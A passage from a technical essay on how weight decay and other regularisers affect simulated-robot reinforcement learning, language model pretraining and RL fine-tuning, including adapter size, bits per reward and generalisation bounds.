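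The penalty may have caused some of this directly. In this version of PPO, the network's layers compute the average action, and a separate list of parameters holds the logarithm of the spread for each control. Liu and colleagues applied L2 to all the weights of the policy network. If those weights included the separate parameters, the penalty pulled each logarithm towards 0 and so each spread towards 1, which would make the robot's movements more random without making the rest of the policy simpler.

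Still, randomness cannot be the whole explanation. The entropy bonus produced most of the randomness that L2 did, but raised the return by only 320, compared with 4,663 for L2. The weight clipping results also support this, because Liu and colleagues clipped only the layers that compute the average action. Clipping improved PPO on five of the nine tasks, while the entropy bonus improved it on two.

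Another possibility is that small weights make the policy easier to train. When the penalty shrinks the weights, it also changes the scale of the network's outputs and gradients. Liu and colleagues suggest both less overfitting and easier optimisation as explanations. They found that in some cases, including PPO on the humanoid, training with the default settings reached a reasonable solution only with a regulariser. In several others, a regularised agent with poor settings did better than an unregularised one with good settings. One would expect these results if the penalty made up for badly chosen step sizes or batch sizes. D'Angelo and colleagues gave a similar account of weight decay in image classifiers.

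The failures of dropout and batch normalisation also have more to do with optimisation than with simplicity. Dropout did harm in 44.4% of cases and batch normalisation in 66.7%, almost always with on-policy algorithms. Both methods make a network behave differently during updates than during play, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the data are no longer truly on-policy and that this disrupts learning. SAC does not need on-policy data, and both methods sometimes helped it.

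### Continued ability to learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data, and it can decline during training. An agent's data change as its policy improves, and the critic's targets change with its own predictions. The networks must therefore keep learning, starting from weights fitted to earlier data.

Large weights can make this harder. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whether the weights are large or small, so each step changes large weights proportionately less. The humanoid's policy ended with a weight norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 30.7 without a regulariser and 8.7 with L2, so a step of the same size would change the L2 policy about 3.5 times as much relative to its weights. If this explanation is right, weight decay should help most in long runs, as it did for DER.

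In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how critics lose plasticity when they learn from a replay buffer. After k episodes, the newest makes up 1/k of the buffer. They prove that, if the critic's targets stay fixed, the gradient at the start of each new round of training shrinks in proportion to 1/k. After 1,000 episodes, the latest therefore contributes a thousandth of the signal it would provide alone. Starting from an earlier solution instead of fresh random weights can also reduce the variety of ways the network can change its outputs.

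Wu and colleagues' remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent experience from the buffer more often. The probability of drawing an experience falls steadily with its age until it reaches a minimum. Despite the name, the method does not shrink the network's weights. They report that it improved three algorithms, including SAC with SimBa. Since the method contains no preference for simple functions, its success shows that agents can gain from better learning on changing data without Occam's razor. However, recent experience also resembles what the current policy will encounter, so part of the gain might have come from more relevant data rather than restored plasticity.

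Plasticity and simplicity are hard to separate in the other experiments. As Lee and colleagues raised the replay ratio from 2 to 16, SimBa's returns kept improving even without resets, while BRO, a rival agent that normally relies on resets, learned almost nothing without them. An architecture chosen for its simplicity therefore also reduced the need for resets, a remedy for lost plasticity. Resets themselves could help for either reason, because fresh random weights restore both the network's ability to learn and its initial bias towards simple functions. The network then fits all the data in the buffer from that starting point.

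A penalty on the distance from the initial weights, instead of the distance from zero, would come closer to separating the two explanations, because it keeps a network near a point from which it could learn, without pushing its weights towards zero. Mastikhina and colleagues included such a penalty among their five critic regularisers. Neither it nor ordinary weight decay improved the return much, so their experiment does not favour one explanation over the other.

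## Weight decay in language models, before and during reinforcement learning

A language model is trained first as a predictor and then as a policy, with the same weights in both roles. If weight decay is an Occam's razor for predictors, it should help in pretraining, and help most when text is scarce.

### One pass or many

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, tested weight decay in models of one billion parameters. Some models read 96 billion tokens once, while others read the same 1 billion tokens 96 times. In the single pass, standard autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, gained nothing from weight decay and learned faster without it. Over 96 passes, removing weight decay made both their loss on held-out text and their benchmark scores much worse.

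This fits the idea that a preference for simplicity matters less as data accumulate. In a single pass over the data, nearly every token is new to the model when it makes its prediction. The training loss therefore measures performance on new text, and a regulariser has little overfitting to prevent.

Ni and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. Over 96 passes through the data, these models did only slightly worse without weight decay. Each pass hides different words, so the model has new predictions to make from the same text, much as in data augmentation.

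Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how best to train on 200 million tokens when computing power is no constraint. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes made the models overfit. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

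| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the largest model did best. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much text to match it.

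Two of their other experiments support the view that strong weight decay compensates for scarce data. In one, they averaged the predictions of several models trained separately. The settings that worked best for a large group usually had half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the settings that worked best for a single model. At 300 million parameters, a model trained with the group settings had a loss of 3.71 on its own, compared with 3.57 for the best single model. But the estimated loss for a very large group was 3.27 with the group settings and 3.34 with the single-model settings. Averaging cancels much of the variation between models, which leaves less for weight decay to suppress.

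In the other experiment, a group of models generated new text, and a model with 300 million parameters was trained from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.1 instead of 1.6. The extra text removed the need for strong decay, even though it came from models trained on the same small corpus.

### Decay as an aid to optimisation

Engineers also use weight decay when a model is trained on each text only once, so preventing overfitting cannot be the main reason. D'Angelo and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that decay works as a penalty in image classifiers, also tested it in this setting. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and found almost no gap between its losses on training text and on new text, even without decay. Yet decay lowered the final training loss, whereas a penalty that gives up some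 fit for simplicity should raise it.

They proposed that decay acts through the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Because Adam's steps do not shrink along with the weights, decay raises this rate. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate throughout training so that the effective rate matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided. In this model, changing the learning rate reproduced decay's full effect on the loss without any preference for small weights.

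The match required 32-bit arithmetic. Engineers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 128 and 256, it can represent only whole numbers. Ni and colleagues warn that without decay the weights grow, and the scores a network converts into probabilities may then reach this range. A rounding error of 0.5 in one score changes the odds of that token by a factor of 1.6. In one GPT-2 experiment, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed late in training, while runs with decay remained stable.

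The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the single-pass result of Ni and colleagues, who saw no gain from decay. The amount of training data per parameter may explain the difference. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, weight decays between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss on new text. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. The GPT-2 model was trained on about 26 tokens per parameter, and the single-pass billion-parameter models were trained on 96.

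### Models that are easier to fine-tune

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual learned these tasks better, sometimes despite performing worse before fine-tuning. One billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with a decay of 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the version with the higher decay was clearly more accurate, despite its higher pretraining loss.

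Some of their measurements suggest that strong decay made the models simpler. A transformer's attention layers use the product of two weight matrices to compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. An L2 penalty on the two matrices acts as an L1-like penalty on their product, as it does on the units of a ReLU network. It therefore favours a product of low rank, which compares tokens in fewer independent ways. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, while the usual 0.1 left it close to its maximum. The gap between the losses on training text and new text also narrowed as the decay increased.

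However, strong decay also allowed a linear classifier to identify the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the models' internal activations, which has no obvious connection with simplicity. Fine-tuning may have gone better because the useful information was already easy to extract. Han and colleagues present these effects as possible explanations and do not separate their contributions.

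All the fine-tuning was supervised, so the models were still trained as predictors. The benefit might extend to reinforcement learning, since it also adapts the same pretrained weights, but these experiments did not test that.

### Settings for reinforcement learning

Many recent recipes use GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with those of the others. Any weight decay in such a run therefore acts only on the policy, so there is no need to separate its effects on the actor and the critic, which was difficult in the robot experiments.

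Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, gave the same weight decay for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with PPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. These are their main settings:

| Model | Pretraining: peak learning rate | Pretraining: weight decay | RL: learning rate | RL: weight decay | RL: KL coefficient |
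|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.00015 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 0.00042 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | not stated | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.00022 | 0.1 | 0.000003 | not stated | 0.001 |

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning has no settled default for weight decay. Recent papers use 0, 0.01 or 0.1, and their KL coefficients range from 0 to 0.05.

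Research on regularising reinforcement learning often concerns the action probabilities instead of the weights. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) address a common problem in which a policy's entropy tends to fall almost to zero, after which the policy writes much the same answer every time. An ordinary entropy bonus did not solve the problem, and with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model it gave lower scores than plain GRPO on five of six benchmarks. They had more success when they varied, during training, the limits that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can change a token's probability. This raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 24.4% to 33.1%.

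### The same decay at different learning rates

A weight decay of 0.1 has much less effect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Because AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each update, a smaller learning rate η also weakens the decay. The figures below are a calculation from this rule for typical settings, not experimental results. They show what would happen if gradients did not restore the weights:

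| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of updates | 100,000 | 400 |
| Total shrinkage | 95% | 0.004% |
| Updates needed to halve a weight | 23,000 | 6.9 million |

The learning rate normally falls during pretraining, and if it averaged half its peak, the weights would shrink by 78%. Llama 2's reinforcement learning made eight updates in each of up to 400 rounds, which would shrink the weights by 0.03%. Even with these adjustments, weight decay shrinks the weights far more in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. Shrinking them by 95% in 400 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 would require a weight decay of about 7,500.

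Over a short run, decay has little effect even compared with the gradient steps, which also shrink at a low learning rate. For a weight of 0.02 and λ = 0.1, decay moves the weight by 0.002η per update, while a typical Adam step is at most about η. If the gradient steps had random signs, they would largely cancel, moving the weight by about 20η after 400 updates. Decay always pulls in the same direction, but it would contribute only 0.8η. After 100,000 updates, the gradient steps would have moved the weight by about 316η, and decay would have contributed 200η if the weight had stayed near 0.02. Reinforcement learning usually ends well before decay can catch up with the noise.

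The weights under AdamW can be treated as a moving average of past updates, an interpretation that Han and colleagues attribute to Wang and Aitchison. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates, which is about 33,000 in pretraining and 10 million in reinforcement learning with the settings in the table. Pretraining therefore gradually discards the random initial weights and the earliest updates, while a reinforcement learning run of 400 updates discards almost nothing.

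Rounding can remove even this small effect. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least 0.4%, so a weight shrunk by one part in ten million rounds back to its original value. The decay has an effect only if the optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

In typical runs, the choice between a weight decay of 0 and one of 0.1 makes little difference to the policy. Neither setting has much effect as an Occam's razor, so the choice is not evidence about whether policies benefit from one.

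### The stage of training or the objective

If an experiment with much stronger decay still found no benefit in reinforcement learning, the reason might be that the model was learning to act, or that it had already been trained. Weight decay reportedly does little in the later stages of training on prediction too.

Kim and colleagues continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text four times raised the model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 35.8%, but changing the weight decay did not help. They had earlier found strong decay essential when training from scratch on scarce data.

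Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that weight decay had only a small and noisy effect in a similar setting, even though overfitting was a real limit. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They could repeat this smaller set 32 times before the models began to overfit.

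The small number of updates may again be part of the explanation. In these experiments one batch holds about 4 million tokens, so 32 repetitions take only about 32 updates. Even at the peak learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by just 1% in that time.

Weight decay may also pull trained weights in the wrong direction. Ko­tha and Liang illustrate overfitting with a linear model with 400 weights. The correct weights for the second task equal those for the first plus small random changes. The model learns the first task from plentiful data, then estimates the changes from a few noisy examples. An L2 penalty on the estimated changes, which keeps the weights close to those learned for the first task, greatly reduces the error and works better than mixing in data from the first task.

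Kotha and Liang treat weight decay as the natural counterpart of this penalty in a language model, and conclude from its failure that fine-tuning needs a different regulariser. But the penalty in the linear model pulls the weights towards the solution of the first task, while weight decay pulls them towards zero and so erodes what the model has already learned. In Bayesian terms, the linear model's penalty corresponds to a prior that the new solution resembles the old one, which is true in this example by construction. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would be a closer counterpart. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has a similar purpose, but it measures distance between output probabilities.

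Combined with the robot experiments, these results cover three of the four possible cases:

| | Starting from random weights | Starting from trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict | Strong decay helps when data are scarce (Kim and colleagues) | Little effect (Kim and colleagues; Kotha and Liang) |
| Learning to act | An L2 penalty on the policy often helps simulated robots (Liu and colleagues) | Not tested in these studies |

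Decay can help both predictors and policies in the first column, but in the first row it stops helping once the weights are trained. This suggests that the stage of training matters more than the objective. The evidence is weak because the robots had tiny networks and a different kind of task, and their gains may have come from easier optimisation.

A controlled comparison would train two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one to predict example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Both would need the same learning rate and number of updates, and would be run at several strengths of decay, chosen by how much they shrink the weights in total. At the usual settings for reinforcement learning, shrinking the weights by 10% or 50% over 400 updates requires a weight decay of about 260 or 1,700, respectively. A further pair of runs could replace decay with a penalty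 on the distance from the base model's weights.

The amount of repetition would also have to match. A policy writes new answers to repeated questions, so the predictor should get a fresh example solution each time a question repeats. Both models need a test on new questions, because question sets for reinforcement learning can be small. *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used only about 700 questions, selected from 21,000, in the reinforcement learning stage of a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

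If decay helped the predictor but not the policy, the objective would be the more likely explanation. If it helped neither, the experimenters could repeat both runs from random weights instead of pretrained ones, on a task simple enough for reinforcement learning to succeed from scratch, such as a small board game. If decay then helped both models, that would suggest the stage of training was the cause.

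## How much a network stores when trained on rewards and on examples

At the usual settings, weight decay has almost no effect on a language model during reinforcement learning. It may also be less necessary there, because a reward gives a network much less to memorise than an example answer does.

### One bit per answer

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer to a mathematics problem and a checking program marks it right or wrong. The mark has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if the model was equally likely to pass or fail. If the model passes 90% of the time, the mark carries 0.47 bits on average, and if it always passes or always fails, the mark carries none.

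An example answer of the same length carries information in every token. A token carries one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the model gave it a probability of one in eight. Language models typically average about one bit per token on their training text, so the example carries about 1,000 bits. The network would have to store roughly that much to reproduce the answer word for word. Learning the method requires storing less, since many of those bits concern phrasing.

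John Schulman derived the limit on rewards for policy gradient methods in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The update from one answer is

(advantage) × ∇ log p(answer)

where the advantage is the reward for the answer minus the average reward for all the attempts at that question. The gradient depends on the words that the model wrote, and it wrote them before it received the mark. Only the advantage depends on how the checker marks answers, so the update can't carry more information about the checker than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, however long the answer and however large the model.

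Thinking Machines Lab compared this limit with the size of an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen network. The standard kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces each weight matrix W with W + BA, apart from a scaling factor. At rank 1, the lowest rank, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gets 8,192 new parameters, compared with nearly 17 million in W itself. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters.

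In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, and the adapter had nearly ten parameters for each bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, so its rewards carried at most that many bits, and a low-rank adapter would still have more parameters.

The experimental results matched the calculation. On two sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 adapters as it did when training all the weights. In SFT, low-rank adapters kept up with training all the weights at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity.

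The limit applies only to the information an update carries about the checker. A network can also store the questions it saw and the words it happened to write. For 10,000 problems, 320,000 bits is 32 bits per problem. An answer that is a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits, so the rewards could in principle carry enough information for the network to memorise every answer. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An agent that also learns a model of its environment can get many more bits from each episode, which gives its predictors more to memorise than its policy.

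### Training thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small an adapter can be. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each frozen weight matrix and draws fixed random matrices that recombine them. Training adjusts only how much of each recombination to add. Layers can share these adjustable amounts, so a whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

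In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. With only 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% after GRPO, which learns from rewards, and 83% after SFT, which learns from examples. With 120 trained parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

The size of these gains depends on an uncertain baseline. In discussing the comparison, Morris and colleagues give the model's score before training as 76%, but their main table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. The table's baselines come from another group's evaluation, so a difference in prompts or scoring might explain the gap, or the 76% might belong to the smaller model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters on rewards added only about 3 points,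 and training 13 on examples made the model worse. The difference between rewards and examples is 8 points with either baseline.

The gains were larger on harder problems. After GRPO on 8,523 difficult problems, the same model had these average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

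Thirteen parameters thus produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model, and 196 produced 87% of it.

The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. The GSM8K run scored about 90,000 answers, so the adapter could store very little of the information the rewards might have carried. It also had no room to memorise answers to 7,500 problems, so it must have learned something that applies to many problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer.

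They also suggest why SFT needs more parameters. An example solution mixes useful steps with its author's habits of wording, and SFT trains the network to reproduce both, which takes up capacity. With rewards, irrelevant wording appears in both right and wrong answers, so its effects cancel out over many samples. However, the experiment changed both the training signal and the source of the text. SFT used solutions from elsewhere, while GRPO used the model's own, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

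The result also varied by model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case a tiny adapter might only have helped it to recall them. All the tests were in mathematics.

### What the adapter memorises

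Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits LoRA adapters can store. They first trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits each, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times as much as the rewards could carry in Schulman's example.

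They then trained one kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers. The base model, Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, already got 77% of new additions right. SFT raised this to between 93.5% and 96.0%, and GRPO raised it to 94.0%.

To separate memory from skill, Tan and colleagues compared how many bits the adapter saved in predicting the training answers with how many it saved on 2,000 unseen ones. They also trained control adapters on other additions and subtracted their result, in case one set of answers was easier to predict. By this measure, SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57, both small amounts for 2,000 examples. GRPO stored some because the model often produced the right answer by itself, and each reward then reinforced every token of that answer.

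In a second task, most questions asked for one field of a personnel record in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. A few asked for a secret, a random number that appeared only in the training answer. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on new records. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and, in a separate version of the task, 60% of the bits in eight-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none in either version.

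The one-bit limit explains the failure. The base model gave a two-digit secret a probability of about 1 in 550. When a secret appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers to the question, and between 0 and 10 of them matched the secret. Even ten matches is fewer than random guessing among all two-digit numbers would be expected to produce. GRPO never produced an eight-digit secret, so it never received a reward for one.

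The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high and only GRPO had a KL penalty. Either difference could have reduced what GRPO stored about the additions. These differences matter less for the eight-digit secrets, because the policy had no rewarded answer to learn from.

Training on rewards exposes a policy to accidental details in an answer only if the policy produces them, so a regulariser has less overfitting to prevent.

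### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of the parameters (14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), although all of them were free to change. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed between 85% and 94%. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and trained only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost identical models that did at least as well on tests.

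The source of the training text explained the difference better than the objective did. DPO, one of the methods that they count as reinforcement learning, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and usually does not sample new ones. This makes it possible to compare both objectives on familiar and unfamiliar text:

| Method | Training text | Parameters left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answers from elsewhere | about 7% |
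| SFT | The model's own correct answers | 91% |
| DPO | Unfamiliar answers | about 7% |
| DPO | Answers like those already used in SFT | 81% |

A KL penalty made almost no difference. GRPO left 69.8% of the parameters unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Path Not Taken* that the sparsity is partly an artefact of number precision. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, which allows a weight of 0.0001 to change by 10%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a test suited to bfloat16 on a newer set of models. They found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, so in some models it changed most of them. SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged.

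The rounding that can cancel weight decay at low learning rates also hides small gradient steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 typical Adam steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that training in 32-bit arithmetic removed all of it without affecting performance.

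The structure of the pretrained weights helps determine which weights reinforcement learning visibly changes. Rounding does not explain this pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined five models that different teams had trained from the same base model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the changed weights of two models was about 0.58 on average, against about 0.43 by chance. They also rearranged the weights of some layers in another model without altering the function it computed. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in training and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to the level of chance.

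A change to few weights can still be complex. If 20% of 7 billion weights change in no regular pattern, just listing which ones changed takes about 5 billion bits. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had nearly full rank, so no low-rank adapter could reproduce them exactly. TinyLoRA's success shows that a different change, with a much shorter description, can achieve nearly as much reward.

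### Staying near the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change in a model's outputs instead of its weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new tasks, but it reduced performance on unrelated tasks much more than reinforcement learning did.

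The KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in this forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. In the image task, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because the trained model ended closer to the base model in KL divergence.

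Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4 and two right answers with probabilities 0.48 and 0.12. A policy that always gives the rarer right answer earns full reward, and its divergence from the base model is 2.12. A policy that always gives the more common right answer has a divergence of 0.73. A policy that drops the wrong answer and keeps the two right ones in their original proportions, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, has a divergence of 0.51, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right.

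Sampling from the base model and keeping only the right answers always gives this closest successful policy. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward also converges to the closest successful policy that the network can represent. They call this preference RL's Razor. The proof assumes that any mixture of two representable policies is also representable, which is not generally true of neural networks. Real training also departs from the prediction when entropy collapses, as in the runs that Chen and colleagues tried to improve, because the policy no longer preserves the base model's proportions among right answers.

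Like a KL penalty, this razor preserves the base model's relative probabilities among right answers, whether or not those answers are simple. Despite its name, it therefore does not favour short descriptions.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the effect came from the source of the training answers or from learning to avoid wrong ones. On the science questions, the source mattered and the use of wrong answers made little difference. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the base model as GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from elsewhere drifted about as far as SFT.

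The image task allowed a more direct test. The network is given a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is right for a 4. Among the label probabilities that give no weight to wrong answers, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated those closest to the base network's, then trained a network on labels drawn from them. This network forgot even less than one trained on rewards. They also found that SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

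With suitable training data, a predictor can therefore stay as close to its starting point as a policy does, or closer. Only the small image task used the specially calculated targets. For language models, the nearest evidence is Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers changes few weights.

### Small adapters that help and small adapters that fail

Low-rank adapters may also keep a policy near its base model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a one-layer network, an upper bound on the KL divergence rises with the adapter's rank. The divergence itself also rose with rank in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Adapters trained without a KL penalty were as accurate as those trained with one and took less time to train. Rottman and colleagues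 call these results exploratory because the theory leaves out most of a transformer and the runs were short.

Training can be unstable even with few parameters. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its adapter from the strongest directions of each weight matrix. Zhu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three ranks and three learning rates. It had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA, and its performance often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. They attribute this to their finding that reinforcement learning normally avoids the weights that contribute most to these directions, while SFT changes them. But TinyLoRA also acts on the strongest directions and trained successfully, so the choice of directions cannot be the whole explanation.

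An adapter's position also matters. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other main layers (the MLP layers), even with the same number of parameters. In Tan and colleagues' smallest model, adapters on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as many random bits as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, so parameter count is only a rough measure of how much an adapter can store.

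### Guarantees for reward-trained models

If a change to a model takes few bits to describe, the Occam bound can limit how much the model has overfitted. The 13-parameter adapter takes 208 bits to describe, given the base model and TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices. With 7,500 problems, the bound implies with 95% confidence that true accuracy is at most about 0.10 below training accuracy. For an adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters, that margin would be 47, which is useless because accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1.

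Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a bound of this kind for language models trained on checkable rewards. Chance affects such a model's score through the choice of training problems and the sampling of tokens in each answer. The three authors drew the random numbers used for sampling separately from the policy, as Ng and Jordan did with simulators, so each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights.

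According to the theorem, with high probability, the true average reward of every fine-tuned model is at least its average on the training problems minus a margin. This margin has nearly the same form as the one in the Occam bound, but uses the number of bits needed to describe the change to the base model instead of K. Scoring more answers to each problem reduces only a small part of the margin. If the change takes 7,000 bits to describe and the model writes 64 answers to each problem, the margin is about 0.56 for 10,000 training problems, 0.08 for 456,000 and 0.03 for 2.5 million.

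To get a short description, Zhu, Alur and Kang trained two models from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. They trained the first, the "teacher", by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64. They then trained the "student", with a TinyLoRA adapter, to match the teacher's probabilities for every token of the student's own answers, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded each of the student's adapter parameters to one of five values, so each takes about 2.3 bits to store.

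Zhu, Alur and Kang tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. On average, the student's adapter was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy but 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so overfitting cannot account for all of the improvement.

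The guarantee applies only to the student. The teacher learned directly from rewards, and its adapter is too large for a useful bound. The student received much more information than one bit per answer, since the teacher gave it a target for every token. When Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a TinyLoRA adapter on rewards without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

The method also needs a lot of data. The four training sets contained between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems, while the research agent HybridResearcher used about 700 questions in reinforcement learning. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training set, and it assumes that the base model did not depend on the training problems. If pretraining included some of them, the base model could already contain their answers, and the description of the change would not include those bits.

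### A simple change to a complicated policy

The base model in the 13-parameter experiment has 7.6 billion weights, which take up about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each. Those weights hold its knowledge of language and mathematics, and the trained policy still depends on them. The adapter's 208 bits describe only how the trained policy differs from the base model.

In the same way, a teacher needs only a few words to tell a trained pianist to play a piece more slowly, but only because the pianist already knows how to play. Measuring a policy by the size of its adapter amounts to using a programming language in which the whole base model is a single built-in command. A policy that is very simple in that language can be very complicated in any ordinary one.

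The generalisation bound depends on the description length of the change to the base model, not of the base model itself, as long as the base model is independent of the training problems. The bound is therefore a reason to prefer changes with short descriptions when training problems are scarce, but it gives no reason to prefer a simple base model or a policy that is simple as a whole.

A change with a short description can also have large effects. An instruction to answer in French takes a few bits to describe, but it alters almost every token and moves the policy far from the base model in KL divergence. Tiny random adjustments to billions of weights would take billions of bits to describe, but they might hardly affect the outputs. A policy trained with a small adapter can therefore end up far from its base model, and a policy that stays close may still differ from it in a complicated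 way.
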